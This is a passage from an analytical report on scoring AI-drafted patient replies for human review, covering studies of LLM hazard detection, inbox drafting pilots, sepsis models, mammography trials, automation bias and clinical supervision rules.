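The language models did much better on 41 scenarios written by physicians than on the real messages. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 81% of the hazards in the scenarios and 30% in the real messages, while GPT-5.5 caught 85% and 32%. When the researchers gave each model eight similar messages with the physicians' labels, both models reached 100% on the scripted scenarios but fell to 22% and 26% on the real messages. The scripted set contained only 27 hazards, so its percentages are rough, but a vendor that tested only on that set could have truthfully advertised a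 nearly perfect tool. Slang may explain part of the gap, since 59% of the real messages contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of the scripted ones.

The study has some weaknesses as a test of what scores can do. The language models gave only a yes or no under one set of instructions, so they had no threshold that could be lowered to catch more dangerous messages. The researchers chose the word-scoring model's higher threshold using the same 2,000 messages it was tested on, so the model would probably do slightly worse on new ones. They also didn't measure how well the medical assistants who normally sort such messages would have done. Nor did they check what happened to the patients, so the results show only how far the tools agreed with physicians about danger.

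### Sorting and drafting in hospital inboxes

Stanford's pilot sorted messages by topic and also excluded some by format. According to Garcia and colleagues, messages got no draft if they weren't in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing for the patient. These exclusions accounted for 20% of the 12,844 replies, and technical problems left another 5% without a draft. The exclusions probably reflect what the software could handle. Even if nobody planned them as a safety rule, they would have sensibly sent a photo of an infected wound to a clinician without a draft.

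The average clinician started from the draft in 20% of the replies that had one. Across all those replies the rate was lower, about one in seven, because some of the clinicians who wrote the most replies seldom used drafts. The 73 clinicians who answered surveys before and after the pilot reported that their workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, although the time they spent on messages didn't change. The pilot had no comparison group, so enthusiasm for a new tool may explain some of the drop.

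Other live systems had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one system where clinicians used 12% of drafts and another where they used 17.5%. In the second system, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

The clearest evidence on review load comes from *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which analysed audit logs, the automatic records of what staff click, for 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. Changes to the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. NYU Stern, New York University's business school, puts the total at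 more than 55,000 messages.

The 19.4% probably refers to messages that staff answered. If so, out of every 100 drafts, about 20 were for messages that staff answered, and staff used about four. Staff may also have seen many of the other 96, and the study found that they added to the review burden. Replies went out about 7% faster, so the drafts were of some use.

A clinic could cut this load by having software predict which messages need a written reply and draft replies only for those. An imperfect score is fairly safe for this use, because a message the software wrongly skips is still in the inbox for a clinician to answer. Using a score to decide which answers get reviewed is riskier, because an answer that wrongly skips review goes straight to the patient.

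Records of what clinicians sent can also reveal omissions, which most automatic scores miss. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft reply was that the medication might require changes to her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. But physicians also edit for style, so how much they change a draft is only a rough measure of its danger.

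### Scores that predicted something else

Some older medical scores failed because they tracked a convenient substitute for what they were meant to measure. One was used to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex illnesses. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with patients' health records at a large teaching hospital.

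The scores predicted costs well. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. Among patients who scored high enough to be picked automatically for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this bias would raise the share of Black patients in that group from 18% to 47%.

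A clinic could easily repeat this mistake with AI answers if it trained a score to predict which drafts clinicians edit, because its logs already contain the edits. The score would then flag long-winded drafts as well as dangerous ones. A score trained on complaints would favour patients who know how to complain.

Epic, which makes the patient-record software that many American hospitals use, offers a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the model's ROC curve was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients, according to MedCity News (2021).

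Epic had claimed much better results. One of the Michigan researchers said the company's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria and considered when the illness began. So a clinic that buys a score for AI answers should ask the vendor what counted as a "harmful" answer and who decided.

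Part of the sepsis score's apparent accuracy may also have come from what doctors already suspected. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients had tests or treatment. An order for antibiotics suggests that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order can look accurate without adding new information.

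Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at all four. It also performed well when the researchers compared it with the moment clinicians first acted on suspected sepsis, so the study is good evidence that a vendor can repair a poor score.

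Most of its alerts are still false. At a threshold that gave 60% recall, precision was between 13% and 26%. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different recall. A sensitivity score is likely to have the same problem if two clinics have different patients or use different models to write their answers.

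The figures also depend on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the new version had a precision of 14.5% when researchers counted each hospital stay once. When they counted every score separately, precision fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. A chatbot's developers must also choose whether to count conversations or messages, and the reviewers' workload depends on which of the two triggers a review.

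Michigan paused the original sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

### How well nurses sort emergencies

People also make mistakes when they score urgency. In most American emergency departments, a nurse rates each arriving patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California from 2016 to 2020.

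No record showed how ill each patient had been on arrival, so the researchers inferred it from the treatment that followed. They counted a nurse's level 3 rating as putting the urgency too low if the patient later needed a life-saving intervention, and too high if the patient needed fewer than two kinds of test or treatment. Clinicians who checked 200 records without seeing the computer's classification agreed with it in 96% of cases.

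By this definition, nurses misjudged 32% of visits. They rated 29% too high and 3% too low, but the 3% is small mainly because critical illness is rare. Of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment, nurses had put just 66% in the top two levels. Their false alarm rate was 17%.

These nurses would have failed the recall standard that Basu and colleagues set for unassisted software, even though they could see the patient and measure blood pressure. The best-balanced single tool in the Medicaid study, which had only a text message to work from, had 59% recall and a 41% false alarm rate. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a clinic shouldn't assume that the staff who now sort its messages would meet the standard.

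The nurses' errors followed patterns that a score could use. Patients who took insulin or a related type of diabetes drug were 30% more likely to be rated too low, and the researchers suggest flagging them automatically, much as a clinic might add points for a blood thinner. Black patients were 18% more likely than white patients to be rated too low, and a model trained to imitate the nurses' ratings could learn that bias.

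### Alerts at banks

Banks use software to flag possible money laundering, such as a run of cash deposits just below the amount they must report. An analyst reviews each alert and, if it still looks suspicious, the bank files a report with the government. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed a group of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 the surveyed banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, roughly one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports.

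Multiplying the two figures gives fewer than two in 1,000, but this may understate the share of alerts that matter, because one report can cover several alerts and police may use a report without contacting the bank. The institute was also campaigning for lighter rules, so it had a reason to stress wasted effort. Even so, the figures suggest that analysts spend most of their time on alerts that produce nothing useful.

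A bank's records of money-laundering alerts don't show how much laundering its software misses. Launderers don't report their own transfers, and the bank has no reason to look again at a transfer that raised no alert. Card fraud is easier to measure because customers check their statements and report payments they didn't make, including ones the bank's software had passed as safe.

People notice some errors in AI answers but miss others. A client may see that a letter names the wrong landlord, but a patient who takes twice her dose of apixaban and then bleeds may never connect the bleeding to the dose.

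### Why records flatter a score

A clinic that looks only at its own records will usually find that its score works well. In the example of 1,000 answers, suppose the clinic holds the 100 high-band answers for review, and reviewers find all 30 wrong ones. Nobody checks the other 900, which contain 20 wrong answers, and a patient complains about one of them. The clinic has now recorded 31 errors, 30 of which the score flagged, so the score's recall appears to be 97%. It is actually 60%, because the score flagged 30 of 50 errors.

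The distortion grows with time if the clinic retrains the score on those records. The recorded errors are in the kinds of answers reviewers checked before, so the retrained score sends reviewers more answers of the same kinds.

Sepsis records have a similar gap. The clinical definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used requires both a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whom nobody suspected or treated. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the tests that later count as evidence of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. The researchers considered this a limited problem in their study because recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new version was introduced.

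Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that intervention can also distort the figures in the other direction, because clinicians act to prevent the outcome that a score predicts. Suppose a score gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of dying, and their doctors respond with a treatment that halves that risk. Fifteen die instead of 30, so the score looks badly calibrated even though the treatment it prompted caused the difference.

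If 30 of them still die, the score looks perfectly calibrated but has saved nobody. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves more generally that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for deciding on treatment. It also shows how an accurate score can do harm. If doctors withhold treatment from patients the score rates as hopeless, more of those patients die, and their deaths seem to confirm the score.

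Operators can preserve evidence of errors by saving the model's original drafts and having reviewers rate them before correcting them. This evidence covers only the answers that someone reviews.

### Sampling the answers nobody reviewed

Lawyers check for relevant documents they have missed by reviewing a random sample of those left unread. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails for those relevant to the case. Software ranks the emails, and lawyers read only those near the top. They call the share of relevant documents among the unread ones the elusion rate. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an early case in which an American judge approved such software, the protocol called for a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents.

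The same method works for AI answers. Suppose a clinic released 10,000 answers without review, and a pharmacist checks a random 300 of them and finds three wrong. The best estimate is that 1% of the 10,000, or about 100, were wrong. With so few errors found, chance could easily have made the count one or six, so the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 20 to 290 wrong answers.

The estimate also gives the score's recall, the share of wrong answers it flagged. If reviewers found 400 wrong answers among those flagged, the score caught 400 of an estimated 500, or about 80%. Given the interval around the estimate, recall could be anywhere from about 58% to 95%. That range is wide, but recall calculated from the clinic's own records would have been close to 100%.

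| Sample | Wrong answers found | Estimate for all 10,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 120 |
| 300 | 3 | 100 | about 20 to 290 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 100 | about 50 to 170 |

Even if a sample contains no wrong answers, the full set it was drawn from could still contain about 120. A more precise estimate requires a larger sample, and at 268 seconds per answer, reviewing 300 answers takes about 22 hours while reviewing 1,200 takes about 89.

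Simple random samples often miss rare, severe errors. If five of the 10,000 answers could kill someone, a sample of 300 has only a 14% chance of including even one of them. The clinic can improve its chances by sampling more heavily where an error would be severe. Say 1,000 of the unreviewed answers mention a dose and 9,000 don't, and the pharmacist checks 150 of each. She finds three errors among the dose answers and one among the others. Scaling up each group separately gives an estimate of 20 errors among the 1,000 dose answers and 60 among the other 9,000, or about 80 in total. Scaling up the combined result of four errors in 300 would give 133, which is too high because dose answers make up half the sample but only a tenth of the unreviewed answers.

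The sample must come from all the unreviewed answers. Some banks check transactions that fall just short of triggering an alert, a practice they call below-the-line testing. This can show that a threshold is slightly too high, but it won't reveal a type of laundering that the software scores near zero. Similarly, a clinic that sampled only answers that had nearly qualified for review would miss the bleach question filed under housekeeping.

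How well sampling works also depends on how carefully people check the sample. In the Medicaid study, three physicians read every message without knowing which the software had flagged, and few clinics can afford that. A clinic can at least mix some flagged answers into the sample and hide the scores, so that the pharmacist doesn't assume every answer is safe. She also needs to see each patient's current prescription, or the clinic will count answers like the apixaban reply as correct.

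## Controlled experiments: score-based assignment and what reviewers catch

Randomised trials assign cases by chance to a new or an old routing rule, so they can show what would have happened under a different rule, which a clinic's own records can't. The strongest evidence that a score can safely determine how much human attention a case gets comes from breast cancer screening.

### One radiologist or two

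In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to screening in which software called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

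Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, brings together the trial's results, which cover almost 106,000 women. (Radiologists use "recall" for calling a woman back for more tests. In the table it keeps its earlier meaning, here the share of all cancers that screening found.)

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
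| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If that figure counts readings, about 88% of the mammograms had one reader instead of two.

Interval cancers show whether the score left too many dangerous images to a single reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines them as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The AI group had slightly fewer, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers could conclude that AI-supported reading was not worse than double reading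 by more than the margin they had set, but not that it prevents interval cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone.

The decision support probably explains more of the extra cancers found than the score-based assignment of readers does. Removing the second reader from seven in eight mammograms is very unlikely to find more cancers by itself. MASAI had no group in which the software only assigned readers, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

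In MASAI, at least one radiologist also read every mammogram, whatever its score. In Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. A rule that left images scoring 9 or lower unread would have missed the rest, about one in eight. MASAI therefore doesn't support a clinic's releasing low-scoring replies without review. The equivalent of the trial's design would be to have one pharmacist read every reply and a second read only the highest-scoring ones.

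In the Norwegian data, a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Some of those interval cancers may not have been visible yet, but the update did not measurably help with the cases that radiologists had missed, where help is most needed. A clinic that updates its sensitivity score should test it on errors its reviewers overlooked as well as on errors they caught.

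### Why mammograms are an easier case than text

In cancer screening, researchers can usually find out whether a result was correct, because a biopsy shows whether a suspicious area is cancer and many missed cancers become apparent within a couple of years. By contrast, a wrong reply to a patient often leaves no trace in any records.

Reading mammograms is also a much narrower task than reviewing draft replies. The question is the same for every mammogram, and the software and the radiologist work from the same image. A draft reply may make 20 claims, omit the one that matters, or rely on a prescription that the software was never given.

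Sánchez's review found a similar divide. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, software that points out growths during the procedure helped doctors find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. In a trial with written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that outscored them. This suggests that they couldn't reliably tell when its advice was better than their own judgment, and reviewers need the same skill to reject bad drafts.

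### Holding all individual advice for a doctor

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a test in a simulated clinic of guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), which interviews patients by text chat. It must not give a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. A second model checks each message before it goes out and rewrites any that contain such advice, with up to three attempts.

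After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads the note and message alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The routing rule doesn't need a sensitivity score because it holds all individualized medical advice for physician review.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, going through each one once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold individual advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had done the interview. They were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another group of physicians graded the results.

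| Outcome | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first, as graded by a language model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Cases where the reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Cases where the reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
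| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The comparison puts the clinicians at a disadvantage, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Physicians are used to giving advice when they see fit, and these physicians had no training in interviewing patients by text without giving advice.

The effect of the edits is more useful for designing a review step than the ranking of the three groups. The reviewers' changes improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. This may be because there was little to correct, since g-AMIE had already put the right diagnosis first in about four cases out of five. The reviewers also edited for purposes such as billing and brevity, which the graders may not have had in mind. Even so, the result suggests that review can make an answer worse. The graders approved of how the reviewers handled the decision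 whether to send the message in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and their usual complaint was poor editing.

Reviewers did consistently correct facts that g-AMIE had invented or misstated. They could check a symptom in the note against the transcript on the same screen, but they had to work through the case themselves to check a diagnosis.

Physicians spent about 40% less time on a review than on a full text consultation in an earlier study. The reviewers still found it demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

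The experiment also shows that a rule about individual advice, like those in AI companies' usage policies, is hard to apply. While building the system, the researchers had three people label whether each of 1,309 turns from earlier conversations contained such advice, and the three agreed on 80%. A clinic that holds only individual advice for review can therefore expect its staff to disagree about which replies the rule covers.

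### The same system with real patients

The follow-up with real patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested live supervision rather than prior review. In the study, 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with a version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched on a shared screen and could interrupt. At the end of the chat, AMIE told patients directly which diagnoses were possible.

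Supervisors didn't have to stop any of the 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3.6%. They stepped in with a comment to three patients, for example to explain when to seek emergency care or to correct AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. The patients were at fairly low risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

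The clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician due to see the patient, which should have provided another check. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read either document. This check was therefore missed in about a quarter of the surveyed visits, even in a closely watched study at a leading hospital. The share across all visits could be higher or lower, because clinicians returned surveys for only 61% of them.

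The study had no comparison group. Google plans a randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, to compare AI with standard practice in online care. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced the planned study in February, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, and said it was subject to ethics approval.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

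To measure how often reviewers stop errors, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually plant them. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI drafts to edit and "send". Four of the drafts were faulty. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the faults:

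- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no mention that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error in the AI drafts, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. The average physician let through two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

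Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty draft unedited. Since two-thirds of the faulty drafts went out with the error in them, roughly a fifth to a third must have been edited but still wrong. An edit in a clinic's log is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer found the problem, since she may have softened the greeting and left the wrong advice in place.

The simulation had no comparison group of physicians who answered the same messages without a draft. Some might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway, so the results can't show how much of the failure was automation bias. Whatever the cause, two-thirds of these errors would have reached patients, which is a problem for a clinic that relies on its reviewers.

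### When the advice is wrong on purpose

A randomized trial in the journal *NEJM AI* measured the effect of bad AI advice on physicians. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the aim as measuring the extent and patterns of automation bias among physicians. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each physician either error-free suggestions or a set containing clinically significant errors that they had inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted the suggestions, and those assigned the flawed set scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning.

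So bad advice still affected the physicians after the course. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so the gap between the two groups combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. If a physician would score 75 alone, 80 with good suggestions and 70 with bad ones, the trial would show a difference of 10 points, but only 5 of those points would be harm.

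In another respect, the trial may understate the danger to reviewers, because physicians who never opened the suggestions couldn't be misled by them, while a pharmacist reviewing a draft has to read it.

### Older models and planted errors

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and a current one would rarely misspell the name of a medicine. Their remaining mistakes may well be harder to spot, since a fluent reply with one outdated dose looks like a correct one.

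Planted errors are also far more common than real ones. In the portal simulation, 22% of the drafts were faulty, compared with 5% in the earlier example of a clinic's 1,000 answers. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers who see an error once a week could catch an even smaller share than these physicians did. But a physician who knows the patient and is accountable for the result might read more carefully than a volunteer reading about invented ones. A correction rate of one-third is therefore a rough starting figure for a clinic with no data of its own.

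The rate may also change as reviewers get used to the system. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The study made a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the clinics could explain the drop. But if regular use of AI does weaken people's own skills, a clinic that measures its reviewers only once will eventually overestimate their skills.

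### Ways to make reviewers catch more

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings shown with AI advice. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers derived both case-level signals from the average of three models from different families. The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

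The traffic light is in effect a sensitivity score that reviewers can use to decide how closely to check an answer. A clinic that already calculates a score to decide which replies to hold could show it to the pharmacist with almost no extra work. However, the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either one might account for most of the effect. Half of the cases contained errors, which made warnings far more useful than they would be in a clinic where 95% of drafts are fine. A green light on a wrong answer could also lead a reviewer to check it less carefully.

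Another approach is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's result, so that it can't influence them. ScreenTrustCAD, another breast screening study, did this with AI as a third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. If the score was above a set level, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than the conventional one.

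If a clinic applied this approach fully to patient messages, the pharmacist would write her own reply before opening the draft, so the draft would save her no time. The clinic could reserve that for the most dangerous subjects. It could also ask her to commit to just one fact before seeing the draft. If the software made her look up and enter the current apixaban dose first, she would type 2.5 mg and then read a reply that recommends 5 mg. The mismatch would be hard to overlook, and the software could flag it automatically.

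Reviewers may also catch more errors if the evidence for each claim appears beside it. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's notes had the transcript on the same screen and were good at correcting invented facts, but Vedadi and colleagues didn't test the screen without the transcript, so how much it helped is unknown. Evidence helps only if it is the right evidence, which in the apixaban case is the current prescription, not the patient's own message.

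### What weak review does to a good score

Whether a review is worth its cost depends partly on the share of errors the reviewer corrects. That share was half in the earlier examples, but the physicians in the portal simulation corrected only about a third. At that rate, with a review cost of 5 units, the lowest risk that justifies a review rises from 10 to 15.

In the example of 1,000 answers, 30% of the 100 high-band answers and 6% of the 200 middle-band answers were wrong. Suppose each wrong answer causes a loss of 200 units.

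| | Reviewers correct half | Reviewers correct a third |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of reviewing a high-band answer | 25 | 15 |
| Net benefit of reviewing a middle-band answer | 1 | −1 |
| Answers worth reviewing | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong answers stopped, out of 50 | 21 | 10 |
| Total net benefit | 2,700 | 1,500 |

The score is equally good in both columns. But with the weaker reviewers, the middle band is no longer worth reviewing, so the clinic releases those answers unreviewed, and 40 wrong answers reach patients instead of 29.

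A better score would make up for only part of this. With a perfect score, which flagged all 50 wrong answers and nothing else, the weaker reviewers would still stop only about 17. The better reviewers stop 21 with the imperfect score, although they have to read 300 answers instead of 50. These figures assume that reviewers never spoil a correct answer, which the g-AMIE results give reason to doubt.

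An organisation should therefore find out how many errors its reviewers correct before paying for a more accurate score. Physicians' results are a poor guide for other professions. A lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a cited case exists, but may have to think through the whole dispute to notice that a letter omits the client's best defence. A financial adviser can easily recalculate a fee, but may not notice that the draft leaves out a pension the client mentioned last year.

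A law firm or bank could measure how often its own reviewers correct errors by planting some in drafts as they enter the review queue. The planted errors should resemble real ones from its records, including omissions, and be rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them. If 20 reviewers each see four over several months, the firm gets 80 results, enough to tell a correction rate of one-third from one of 60%. The software must block every draft with a planted error, even if the reviewer approves it, so that none reaches a client.

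## How medicine assigns supervision and responsibility

Long before they had AI, hospitals had to decide how much to check the work of trainees, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who provide much of their care. Regulators now borrow from the rules for these staff and for pharmacists when they write rules for software.

### Trainees gain independence task by task

Newly qualified doctors in American hospitals spend several years as residents, treating patients while they learn a specialty. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education defines three levels of supervision for them. Under direct supervision, a senior physician is in the room or watches by video. Under indirect supervision, she is elsewhere but immediately available. Under "oversight", she reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback. First-year residents start with direct supervision.

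The level of supervision depends on the task as well as the person. A resident may manage routine asthma alone but still need a senior physician beside her for a spinal tap. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, formalized this practice with "entrustable professional activities", units of work that supervisors hand over once they have seen a trainee do them well enough. At the lowest of his five levels the trainee only watches, and at the highest she supervises others.

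Some events, such as moving a patient to intensive care, require a resident to call her supervisor whatever her level of training. For everything else, she has to recognize when a case is beyond her ability. A resident who is sure of a wrong answer doesn't call anyone, and a routing rule based on a model's confidence has the same weakness.

### Chart-review quotas

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants examine patients, make diagnoses and prescribe. More than half of American states let nurse practitioners do this without a physician's supervision. In the other states they need an agreement with a physician, who may have to review a share of their charts. Missouri requires the physician to review at least 10% of a nurse practitioner's charts every two weeks, and 20% of the charts that include prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids. Georgia requires physicians to review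 10% of ordinary charts every year, every chart with a controlled drug prescription at least quarterly, and every chart with a bad outcome within 30 days of the outcome's discovery.

Both states in effect use a crude sensitivity score based on the type of drug. The quotas stay the same however good a nurse practitioner's record is, whereas residents are supervised less as they improve.

A quota catches few errors directly, like any review that checks only a sample of past work. Most of its benefit depends on whether the physician who finds one mistake looks for others like it.

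### The pharmacist's check

A pharmacist checks every prescription before the patient gets the drug, whoever wrote it. Since the 1990s, federal law has required Medicaid prescriptions to be screened for wrong doses, duplicate drugs, allergies and dangerous combinations, and most states have extended the duty to other patients. The prescription itself triggers the check, rather than a score, so the check doesn't cover advice that involves no new prescription, such as the clinic's reply about the missed apixaban tablet.

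People who have to check everything may not check each item carefully. In 2016, *Chicago Tribune* reporters took prescriptions for pairs of drugs that are dangerous together to 255 pharmacies, and 52% of them sold both drugs without a warning. Pharmacy software can flag such pairs, but it also flags many harmless ones, and pharmacists under pressure to work fast get used to dismissing the alerts.

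### Does more supervision help patients?

*Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education* (Finn et al., 2018) reports a randomised trial at Massachusetts General Hospital. Twenty-two senior physicians each worked under two arrangements. In one, they joined the residents' daily rounds for patients already admitted, and in the other they stayed away but remained available. There were 91 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with the extra supervision and 108 without it, but the difference could be due to chance. Residents felt less autonomous when the senior physician was there.

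*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin et al., 2013) compared nights when a specialist was present with nights when residents could only phone one. Among 1,598 patients, the specialist's presence made no significant difference to deaths or length of stay. Both trials tested adding supervision for people who already had some, so their results don't support removing existing supervision.

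*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner and colleagues, 2016) compared states with stricter and looser rules for nurse practitioners. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's check-up by 3 to 16% and had no measurable effect on infant mortality. But infant mortality is a crude measure of how well someone handles routine visits. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals, where nurse practitioners can work without supervision. Nurse practitioners there kept patients 11% longer than physicians did, and preventable hospital admissions within 30 days were 20% higher among their patients. Emergency patients were probably sicker and harder to diagnose than those at a check-up, which may explain the different results.

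Adding someone with different knowledge brought the largest benefit. When a pharmacist joined the morning rounds of one Boston intensive care unit, preventable harm from drug orders fell from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days (Leape and colleagues, *Pharmacist Participation on Physician Rounds and Adverse Drug Events in the Intensive Care Unit*, 1999). This was a before-and-after study, but a similar unit without the pharmacist saw little change.

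### Utah applies the trainee model to software

Utah's prescription pilots start with full supervision and reduce it as the software builds a record. Doctronic's pilot renews existing prescriptions. Nolla Health's newer pilot writes new prescriptions for acne, as described in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
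|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication | 8 acne creams and gels |
| A physician reviews each prescription before release | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each prescription after release | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
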